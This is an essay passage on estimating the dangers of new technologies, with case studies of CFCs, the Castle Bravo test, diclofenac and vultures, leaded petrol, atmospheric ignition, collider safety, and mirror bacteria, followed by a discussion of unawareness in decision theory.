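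An action that neither people nor nature has tried has no record from which to estimate its danger. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that become possible only with new technology, and they extend their limit on the risk of disaster to particle colliders only because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature. An engineered microbe unlike anything that has ever lived has no such natural record, and a record could begin only once someone made the microbe.

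## New technologies whose worst harms no assessment had flagged

Before releasing something with no safety record, people usually list the ways it might do harm, check each one and decide whether the results are good enough. Chlorofluorocarbons, an American bomb test and a painkiller for cattle all looked acceptable on the questions people had thought to ask. All three then did serious harm that surprised even specialists.

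### A refrigerant that was safe to breathe

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and a leak could kill a family. Around 1930 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed a replacement, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They checked for the dangers of the old refrigerants. Guinea pigs breathed the new gas and survived, and Midgley inhaled it and blew out a candle in front of an audience of chemists to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, the leading brand, Freon, had 15 per cent of the refrigerant market by 1938, and annual sales of aerosol cans that used CFCs as a propellant reached 2.3 billion by 1968.

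The tests gave correct results, but they did not cover what happened to the gas after it leaked. In 1930 that would have been hard to find out. Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the ozone layer that year, and it involved only oxygen. Nobody could detect CFCs in ordinary air until about 1970, when James Lovelock did so with an instrument he had invented.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland tried to work out where all this gas was going. They went through the usual ways in which a gas leaves the lower atmosphere and found that none of them worked. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out. They do not react with the molecules that break down most other pollutants, and the sunlight that reaches the ground passes straight through them. They therefore drift upwards for decades until, 20 to 40 kilometres up, they meet ultraviolet light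 strong enough to split them and release chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

After a chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule, a second reaction frees the chlorine to destroy many more. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, and that at the production rates of the time their concentration would eventually level off at 10 to 30 times what it was then. Because the gas rises slowly, the damage would keep growing for a while even after production stopped.

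CFCs passed Midgley's safety tests because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason they survive long enough to reach the ozone layer and damage it.

Molina and Rowland's warning covered only reactions between gases, and they noted that almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaves on the surfaces of particles. Ten years later the models still predicted only small changes in ozone. British scientists had measured ozone over Antarctica since 1957–58, and the spring values had been dropping since the mid-1970s, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, the British team behind these measurements, objected in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985) that the models described a latitude of 30 degrees north and that people had accepted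 their results "by default as global estimates". In *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, Solomon, Garcia and colleagues put the loss at about 30 per cent and proposed that reactions on particles were responsible.

An American satellite had also been measuring ozone over Antarctica, but its scientists had reported nothing unusual, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*. Their software flagged very low readings as probable errors because nobody had ever seen ozone that low.

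Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs. Joe Farman, who led the British team, later wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the problem was in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". I think that is fair, because the first warning came more than forty years after CFCs were first sold, from two chemists who were curious about where the gas went.

### A bomb test and its missing fallout

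On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

The usual explanation for the Castle Bravo test's unexpectedly high yield is that the bomb's designers misjudged the lithium in the fuel, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* still gives a version of it. Lithium has two stable isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, although fast neutrons can produce tritium from it too.

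Lithium-7 appears to have contributed little to the unexpectedly large yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo test, so the test is a weaker example of a danger missed because nobody asked about it. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) confirms that knowledge of lithium-7 was poor. A paper published on the day of the test put the likelihood of one tritium-producing reaction at about a seventh of the modern value for the total. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate close to today's, mostly from measurements that already existed. But when Bates and Chadwick's colleagues simulated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and scientists at Livermore got similar results with their own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but they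 think the reason may never be fully known.

The designers' prediction would apparently have been almost as inaccurate even if they had made the measurement that people believed for decades would have prevented the surprise.

The planners misjudged where the radioactive debris would go, and that error did more to harm people than the size of the yield. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history of the test for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that the designers had told the test's scientific leaders to allow for a yield of about 15 megatons, and that safety measures for people assumed at least that much.

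The Bravo planners' main precedent was Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton test at a nearby atoll in 1952. Search teams could account for only about 5 per cent of Mike's debris. The favoured explanation was that the explosion had carried most of it into the stratosphere, where it stayed until it had spread out and lost most of its radioactivity. At the assumed rate of 5,000 feet an hour, any debris that did fall from that height would take more than 12 hours to reach the ground, and by then it would no longer be dangerous. So the planners calculated Bravo's fallout from a column of debris 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere.

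The planners took several precautions. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of the 6 that past experience suggested, included finer particles than before, which doubled the size of the danger zone, and widened the zone's edges from 10 degrees to 15. They also didn't fully trust that the stratosphere would trap the debris, so they still required winds that would blow the cloud away from inhabited islands.

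Bravo's cloud spread at the bottom of the stratosphere until it was about 100 miles across, about 44 times the area of a source 15 miles wide, and coarse coral debris fell from it. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was landing on uninhabited islands 110 miles away, and about 665 people on other islands received too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened at the predicted yield as well, because the cloud from a later 7-megaton test was 45 miles wide within ten minutes and still growing.

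All the safety margins enlarged numbers already in the calculation. None allowed for the possibility that the dangerous part of the cloud was the part the planners had left out. In July 1953, one scientist had reported possible fallout from the top of Mike's cloud, but the planners regarded the matter as academic.

I suspect that much of Mike's missing debris fell into the sea. After Bravo, scientists sampled the ocean to map the fallout from another test in the series, which Kunkle and Ristvet say nobody had done before. So the planners had assumed that debris nobody had found had not come down, which is the same mistake as assuming a drug has no risk because a short trial recorded no events.

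### An old painkiller and India's vultures

Diclofenac came on the market in 1973 and became a common painkiller for people. Its patent expired in the early 1990s, cheap Indian versions appeared, and farmers began giving it to their cattle in 1994.

*The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) describes the collapse of India's vulture population. The country may have had more than 50 million vultures, and within a few years over 95 per cent of them were gone. People blamed a new disease, pesticides and even deliberate poisoning by Western countries. In 2004 Lindsay Oaks and colleagues traced the deaths to diclofenac. A vulture that ate a carcass containing even a small residue of the drug developed kidney failure and died within weeks.

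Doctors had two decades of evidence that the drug was safe for people, and it did cattle no harm, but nobody had thought to test it on vultures, which eat dead cattle. The drug, the cattle and the vultures were all familiar, and only the combination was new. It was especially common in India, where Hindus do not eat cows and Muslims do not eat animals that died without halal slaughter. Farmers there relied on vultures to clear away the carcasses, and a flock could strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes.

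Without vultures the carcasses rotted in the open or ended up in rivers, and they fed rats and feral dogs, which spread disease. To estimate the cost in human lives, Frank and Sudarshan compared districts whose habitat suited the affected vultures with districts where it did not. Nobody had counted the birds before the collapse, so they used maps of each species' range. Their estimate is the difference between two changes:

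(change in death rate where vultures had been common) − (change where they had been rare)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national improvement in medicine. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths. In the 153 districts with complete records from 1988 to 2005, the groups followed parallel paths until 1993 and then diverged. Frank and Sudarshan's preferred estimate is that the loss of vultures added 0.48 deaths per 1,000 people each year in 2000–2005, an increase of 4.7 per cent.

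They estimate 104,386 extra deaths a year in a sample of 430 million people. A rate of 0.48 per 1,000 across the whole sample would give about twice that number, so I would treat it as a rough figure. The estimated rate rises to 1.26 per 1,000 if the calculation does not allow for separate trends in each state. In a larger sample of 324 districts with less complete records, it falls to 0.26 or less once those trends are included, and zero is then within the margin of error. For urban areas, zero is still outside the margin of error even in the larger sample.

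Other evidence supports this. In the main comparison, deaths rose more in districts with many livestock, as expected if carcasses were the cause. Faecal bacteria in urban water more than doubled relative to the comparison districts, and national sales of rabies vaccine rose steeply after 1996. A cattle painkiller therefore quite likely led indirectly to many human deaths, though the exact number is much less certain.

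### Leaded petrol, which people did warn about

Some harms that look like surprises were foreseen. In 1921, before his work on refrigerants, Midgley discovered that tetraethyl lead stops car engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and public-health scientists warned about lead in exhaust fumes before leaded petrol first went on sale in 1923. The following year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to tetraethyl lead.

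In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public noticed. The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which spent some months examining drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, though it acknowledged that longer experience might show harm and urged the government to keep studying the question. Scientists paid by the industry did most of the research over the next few decades. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

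An agent with a danger prior and an ordinary knowledge of chemistry and medicine would have flagged leaded petrol at once, simply because lead is poisonous, but it would not have flagged CFCs in 1930.

### How often somebody had given a warning

The European Environment Agency, an EU advisory body, published two large collections of such histories, both titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. The first has 14 case studies, including ones on asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease. Contributors had to establish when the first credible scientific warning appeared and when regulators acted on it. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the editors told them to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not with hindsight.

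The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which summarises the first volume, reports that the gap between early warnings and action was often decades long and sometimes more than a century. Hansen and Tickner say in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, that in most of the cases early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The agency's *Late lessons II Chapter 1 Introduction* says lead in petrol is one of the "long-known" issues added in that volume. The agency also suggests in *Science for precautionary decision-making* that a lack of political will mattered more in these cases than a lack of trustworthy information.

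This is a serious objection to the idea that the worst harms of new technologies come as a surprise. If someone usually foresaw the danger, a better danger prior would matter less than a willingness to heed warnings.

But the agency does not claim that all harms came with warnings. *Twelve late lessons* describes CFCs before 1974 as a strong candidate for true ignorance, in which people fail to appreciate even the possibility of the harm. Another example is diethylstilboestrol, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women and that harmed their children years later, to everyone's surprise. The agency also separates what decision-makers don't know from what nobody knows. An agent that had read everything ever published could largely cure the first kind of ignorance, but not the second. (The formal treatment of possibilities that nobody has conceived of is a subject of its own.)

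In these histories, a warning counted as early if it came well before regulators acted, even if it came long after the first use. For asbestos, benzene and several other hazards, the first signs were obvious short-term injuries, and the slower diseases became apparent only later, sometimes after decades. Such warnings depend on somebody already having been hurt, so they are very useful to a regulator who can still withdraw a product but useless to an agent whose first mistake is final. The warnings about leaded petrol did come before the first sale, but only because lead had already poisoned so many people in other ways.

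Another difficulty is that these studies start from known disasters and look back for warnings, while a decision-maker has the warnings and must guess which of them will prove correct. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 new technologies attract a warning from someone, that 20 of the 1,000 turn out to be seriously harmful, and that 18 of those 20 had attracted a warning. A historian would find that 90 per cent of the disasters had early warnings, but a regulator who acted on every warning would be right less than 4 per cent of the time.

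The agency also looked for false alarms. It found none convincing enough for the first volume. For the second, researchers reviewed 88 cases that people had called false alarms and accepted only four. Dialogue Earth reports that about a third of the 88 involved evidence of a real risk, and that another third were still unresolved.

An opinion piece published by the Cambridge Network raises the good objection that the definition kept the number of false alarms low. An alarm counted as false only if regulators had acted on it and there was high confidence that the risk was small, so a groundless scare that regulators ignored could not count. The 88 cases were also not a sample of all warnings, because critics had already singled them out. The count does show that people are too quick to call a warning false, but it is weak evidence of how many of the warnings an agent might hear are true.

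### Where the questions come from

Assessors mostly look for kinds of harm that have happened before. Midgley's team tested for poison and fire because those were the dangers of the old refrigerants. The Bravo planners put margins around quantities they had learned to measure in earlier tests. Doctors and vets look for harm to the patient because bad drugs have usually harmed patients.

After a disaster, people add a check for the harm that earlier assessments missed. Manufacturers now check whether a refrigerant damages the ozone layer. Many of them replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which pass that test because they contain no chlorine. But hydrofluorocarbons turned out to be such powerful greenhouse gases that governments agreed in 2016 to cut back on them as well. India banned diclofenac for animals in 2006, but farmers could still use aceclofenac, a related drug that, as Frank and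 Sudarshan note, quickly turns into diclofenac in the body. The government has since banned several other painkillers that kill vultures, though Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500,000 people dying* (2024) reports that pharmacies still widely sell the banned drugs.

In 1994 the missing experiment was one of an enormous number of possible experiments, and it looks easy now because we know about the vultures. Testing 1,000 drugs on 100 kinds of wild animal would mean testing 100,000 pairs, and hardly any would reveal a problem. Frank and Sudarshan admit that it is "easy to be wise after the fact", but they still find it plausible that India could have avoided the collapse by testing chemicals on at least its keystone species, the few that hold an ecosystem together.

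The history of Bravo makes me take this complaint more seriously. If weapons scientists could be wrong for decades about which fact they had missed, other confident accounts of what an assessor should have asked may also be wrong.

Some warning signs, though, can be checked without knowing what the harm will be. The European Environment Agency points out that CFCs were new to nature, lasted a long time and were bound to spread everywhere. People could have known from the outset that any harm they caused would take many years to go away. The agency suggests screening out potential hazards by their persistence and their tendency to build up in living things, to reduce the size of future surprises. A screen for persistence would have caught CFCs, but probably not diclofenac. The drug was already familiar, and it did not need to last long to harm vultures, which would find a carcass within hours.

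A more useful question is where a substance will go and what it will meet there. For diclofenac, the answer would have included vultures, because Indian farmers knew that vultures ate their dead cattle. An assessor would still have had to run the experiment, but on a handful of species instead of a hundred. The Bravo planners did ask where the debris would go, but their answer was wrong, even though it fitted the evidence from the earlier Mike test. In 1930, an assessor could have traced CFCs to the upper atmosphere but not predicted what they would do there, because nobody yet knew enough chemistry.

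By 1974 enough of that chemistry was known for Molina and Rowland to work out a danger that nobody had yet observed. They used laboratory data on how fast the relevant reactions run and how strongly the molecules absorb ultraviolet light. They had no measurements of ozone loss, no victims and no earlier case of a gas that behaved this way.

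## Working out the danger from theory before the first trial

By the time Molina and Rowland did their calculation, CFCs had already spread throughout the atmosphere. In a few cases, scientists have tried to calculate the danger before the first trial, because the harm they feared was so large that nobody could have learned from it.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

At a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere by nuclear fusion. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made a patch of air hot enough for this, the energy released might heat the air next to it enough to fuse too, and the reaction could spread around the world.

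Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe what followed. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to consult the physicist Arthur Compton, and the two concluded that only further experiments could confirm that a bomb would not ignite the air. Hans Bethe estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely. But when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument a year later in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602.

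They compared two rates. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat.

They didn't know the rate of heating, so they used a figure that was almost certainly too high. Their more pessimistic version assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that came close enough to touch would fuse, however slowly they were moving, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). In reality, nuclei repel each other electrically, and slow ones hardly ever fuse.

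Heat loss was much better understood. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby.

The losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. They were uneasy that it shrank as the air got hotter, to about two at 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees.

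The worry continued with hydrogen bombs, which could be up to a thousand times as powerful. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates, but didn't tell the young physicists who used it why the measurements were needed. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so its guess had overstated the danger.

An upper bound requires much less knowledge than a prediction. In LA-602, Konopinski and his colleagues only had to show that the most energy nitrogen fusion could release was less than the air would lose, without predicting how much nitrogen would fuse. Eight years later, the designers of Castle Bravo tried to predict its yield and underestimated it by more than half.

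Their bound still depended on having described the process correctly. Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they left open a "distant probability" of the reaction spreading in some more complicated way, and called for more work. He is also puzzled by a story that Compton would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. It is hard to see how anyone got such a number, because comparing heating with cooling doesn't produce a probability.

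### Collisions that nature has already tried

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in a new accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth, so four physicists reviewed the ways it might. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) covers a black hole that swallows the planet, the vacuum decay described earlier, and a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A strangelet might turn every nucleus it absorbs into more of itself.

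"Review of Speculative 'Disaster Scenarios' at RHIC" relied on theory to assess the danger from black holes. It put the strength of gravity in a RHIC collision at 10⁻²² or less, on a scale where 1 means that gravity is as strong as the nuclear force.

Theory was less conclusive about vacuum decay, but collisions like those planned at RHIC had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space and include heavy nuclei, have been colliding for billions of years. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had calculated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened close enough, and long enough ago, for their effects to have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹. Dividing the second number by the first gives a limit on the risk of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

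A strangelet would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it could last, a collision could make one, and the lump carried a negative charge, since a positive one would repel nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues gave reasons to doubt each condition. They added that cosmic-ray iron hits iron on the Moon's surface about 60 billion times a second, or about 10²⁸ times in 5 billion years, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

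No person had performed this experiment, but cosmic rays striking the Moon provided an enormous number of precedents. The analogy is imperfect, though. RHIC's beams meet head-on and their momentum cancels, so a strangelet could be left almost at rest. One made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving so fast that it might break up before it stopped. RHIC also uses gold, which is about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays.

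Dar, De Rujula and Heinz proposed a repair in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). They considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space, where some collisions leave slow debris. New stars would sweep up any strangelets, and a dangerous one would convert its star in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare.

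This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that decayed after a millionth of a second would disappear long before it reached a star but might last long enough at RHIC to do harm. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this, but objected that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Kent (2000) later examined such loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, and noted that they do not affect the theoretical case against strangelets.

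The loopholes have the same form as Goodman's "grue". In each, nature behaves as usual in every collision so far and differently in the one people are about to cause. The physicists dismissed these possibilities because of their firm prior beliefs about which laws are plausible, though those beliefs were much better supported than an ordinary hunch.

According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, advances in string theory undermined the assumptions behind the claim that colliders of the time could not make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be far stronger at very short distances, and the Large Hadron Collider might produce tiny black holes.

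Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly, by a process Stephen Hawking had predicted. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines what would happen if one did not evaporate.

Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more than enough energy to make any black holes the LHC could make. If these black holes had an electric charge, the Earth would stop the lighter ones and the Sun the heavier ones, so the survival of both suggests that charged black holes are not a danger. The danger from neutral black holes is harder to rule out, because a fast one made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth or the Sun with hardly a collision, while a slow one made by the LHC might stay in the Earth and grow.

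Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for objects dense enough to stop a fast neutral black hole, and chose white dwarfs and neutron stars, the compact remains of dead stars. Their argument depends on the distance beyond which gravity has its normal strength.

- If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer to grow than the Earth has left.
- If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would destroy white dwarfs far too quickly. In the most extreme cases, a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun would survive only a few thousand years, but astronomers know of many that are over a billion years old.

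The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every distance. When Giddings and Mangano were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value least favourable to their conclusion, such as the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

In a talk at Oxford, Mangano put the probability of disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Any long physics paper is more likely than that to contain a mistake.

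Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this complaint into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety study estimates P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that people need is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a study finds a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

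P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated one in a billion, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A new calculation that lowered the calculated figure to one in a trillion would leave the total risk almost unchanged.

The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz calculated a risk below two in a billion per year, but their argument has about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to 0.3 per cent.

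Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because he didn't know about radioactive heating. That was an error of theory, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed it. Their example of a model error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test, where they blame the error on the neglect of lithium-7, though that explanation now looks doubtful. They also note that the RHIC collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety argument ignored survivorship bias.

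The formula's weakness is that it needs P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, as an input. This is the danger prior that people would have had without the argument, which is the number that theory was supposed to supply. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in 10,000, then P(X|not A) must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument.

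That seems too harsh on the LHC. A mistake in the section on white dwarfs wouldn't stop black holes from evaporating, and most mistakes in safety arguments don't make the world any less safe. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody needs a proof of safety before dropping a pencil, because there is no plausible way for dropping it to end the world, and holding on to it is just as likely to cause a disaster.

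They advise adding independent arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did. If three arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least one in 10,000, and adding more arguments that rely on it doesn't lower that minimum.

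### A warning about bacteria that do not exist

Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed building blocks and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. So unlike the collider experiments, creating a mirror bacterium has no natural precedent.

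Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create a mirror organism. Some of them had hoped to make one, and most had at first doubted that it could be very dangerous. Their argument has five main steps.

1. A mirror bacterium would work as well as the ordinary one it copies, as long as its food was either mirror-image too or had no handedness. Food without handedness is common enough in nature, including inside animals, for many bacteria to grow on it.
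2. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and reversed molecules would not fit. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally alerts the immune system, and did not reliably trigger antibodies.
3. Bacteria often get into the body through small injuries and the lining of the gut, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might multiply instead, and could kill the host. They would need no special adaptation to a host, so they might infect many species of animals and plants.
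4. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators and natural antibiotics might not work either.
5. Once they had spread, nobody could remove them. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but not whole ecosystems.

The first step follows from the symmetry of chemistry and is close to certain. The second is weaker because the experiments used single molecules, and an immune system might still respond to a whole mirror bacterium in some other way. The third and fourth depend on how bodies and ecosystems behave, which biologists often mispredict even for ordinary species. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge that mirror bacteria would be worse at finding food, since most chiral nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them. They call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say only that they cannot rule out the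 worst case.

An argument this uncertain could never show that something is safe, because the chance of a flaw in it would far outweigh a calculated risk of one in a billion. But it can be good enough for a warning. In the formula of Ord and colleagues, P(X) is at least P(X|A) P(A), where X is the disaster and A is the argument being sound. If a sound argument would imply a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the argument has an even chance of being wrong, the risk is still at least 5 per cent.

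An agent that heeded every such warning would do very little, so it also matters how much is lost by holding back. Adamala and colleagues argue that little would be lost by not making mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules may make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. Engineers could try to make the bacteria unable to live outside a laboratory, but the bacteria might evolve to overcome this limit, and other people could build versions without it.

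The main practical dispute is about where research should stop. In 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the 38, told *Nature* that almost everyone agrees mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing it is still proving difficult, because research on mirror molecules is valuable and some of it brings mirror life closer. Adamala and colleagues would forbid attempts to create mirror organisms and restrict the most complete sets of components, but add no new limits on other work with mirror molecules.

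They planned a series of meetings for 2025 at which other researchers could challenge their findings. In July 2026 the White House barred federal funding for mirror-life research as part of a wider policy on dangerous biology. Scientists who break the policy can lose their federal grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The policy does not cover privately funded work, and extending it to that work would need a new law. Huxiu reports that no government has yet banned mirror-life research by law and that scientists disagree about whether governments should. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, puts the first mirror organism 10 to 30 years away.

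That leaves time to study the weaker steps. Adamala and colleagues suggest testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which doesn't require making a mirror bacterium. Still, nobody will ever confirm the warning by observation, and people may never find out if it is wrong.

### When theory is enough

The reactor at 81 degrees poses the same question as the atmosphere in 1945, namely whether it gains heat faster than it loses it. Suppose that at 80 degrees the reaction produces 50 kilowatts and the cooling system can remove 100. As a rule of thumb, reactions double in speed with every 10 degrees. Cooling improves only in proportion to the difference between the reactor and its cooling water, which is at 20 degrees. At temperature T the two rates are

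heat produced = 50 × 2^((T − 80)/10)

heat removed = 100 × (T − 20)/60.

At 81 degrees the reaction produces about 54 kilowatts of heat and the cooling system can remove about 102. The rates become equal near 93 degrees, and above that the reactor runs away. The agent has found this limit, and learned that 81 degrees is well below it, without any accidents in its record.

Theory is enough here for the same reasons as in LA-602. The agent knows how the harm would happen, and only two rates matter. The margin is also wide enough that the rule of thumb could be well off without changing the answer at 81 degrees. At 92 degrees, the same theory would leave almost no margin, so the agent should not rely on it.

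Few new technologies meet all three conditions. In 1930 nobody knew how chlorine destroys ozone, so no safety margin could have helped. The mechanism for mirror bacteria is reasonably clear, but an ecosystem has too many interacting parts for anyone to calculate even a generous bound on the harm. An agent that learned its theories from data can also bound harm this way, but only as far as those theories hold outside the data.

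Even in the reactor, the calculation covers only overheating. At 81 degrees the mixture might also start forming a by-product that dissolves the seals, and no one could tell this from the two rates.

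## Hazards that are missing from the list of possibilities

Suppose the agent running the reactor lists three ways the batch at 81 degrees could turn out. It gives 90 per cent to "the batch goes well", 6 per cent to "the mixture overheats" and 4 per cent to "a pump stalls". A by-product that dissolves the seals is not on the list. The agent has not judged how likely this is, but because its three probabilities add up to 100 per cent, it acts as if dissolved seals were impossible.

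Economists and philosophers use the term unawareness when a hazard is missing from an agent's list of possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could factor that possibility into its decision without gathering evidence or thinking further. A glassmaker in 1850 who had no concept of radioactivity was unaware in this sense. So is an engineer who knows that solvents attack rubber but doesn't think of it when making a decision. In both cases, the decision doesn't take the hazard into account.

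Steele and Stefánsson take one of their examples from Australia, where in the 1920s people released a moth to eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. They imagine a conservationist who considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and leaves out the possibility that it will eat native plants and become a pest itself. In reality the moth got rid of the cactus and the release turned out well, but some other imported predators turned out less well.

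### Why Bayes' rule cannot add a possibility

The agent with the two buttons updated using Bayes' rule, which starts by multiplying the probability of each possibility on the list. A possibility missing from the list has no probability to multiply, so the rule cannot update it.

Suppose the agent runs the batch and finds a puddle under the reactor. It thinks a puddle has a probability of 0.001 if all is well, 0.01 if the mixture is overheating and 0.02 if a pump has stalled. Bayes' rule then gives 39 per cent to "all is well", 26 per cent to overheating and 35 per cent to a stalled pump. All three explain the puddle poorly, but the rule compares them only with one another. The seals are actually dissolving, but that possibility is not on the agent's list, so it will inspect the pump instead.

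Evidence cannot raise the probability of a possibility that is listed at zero, just as it cannot for one that is missing, because zero times anything is zero. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but did not conceive that the bowls could cause the fever.

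Karni and Vierø point out that in the Bayesian picture, evidence can rule out possibilities but never add new ones. Yet Columbus could not have listed "discovers a new continent" among the possible outcomes of his voyage, and afterwards everyone had to include that possibility.

Most work on uncertainty in economics doesn't deal with hazards that are missing from the list of possibilities. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2014) separates models in which the decision-maker doubts the probabilities from models in which the list is incomplete. The standard theory, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, assumes a complete list. Many of its critics replaced Savage's single prior with a set of priors but still assumed that the list was complete.

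### Adding "something else"

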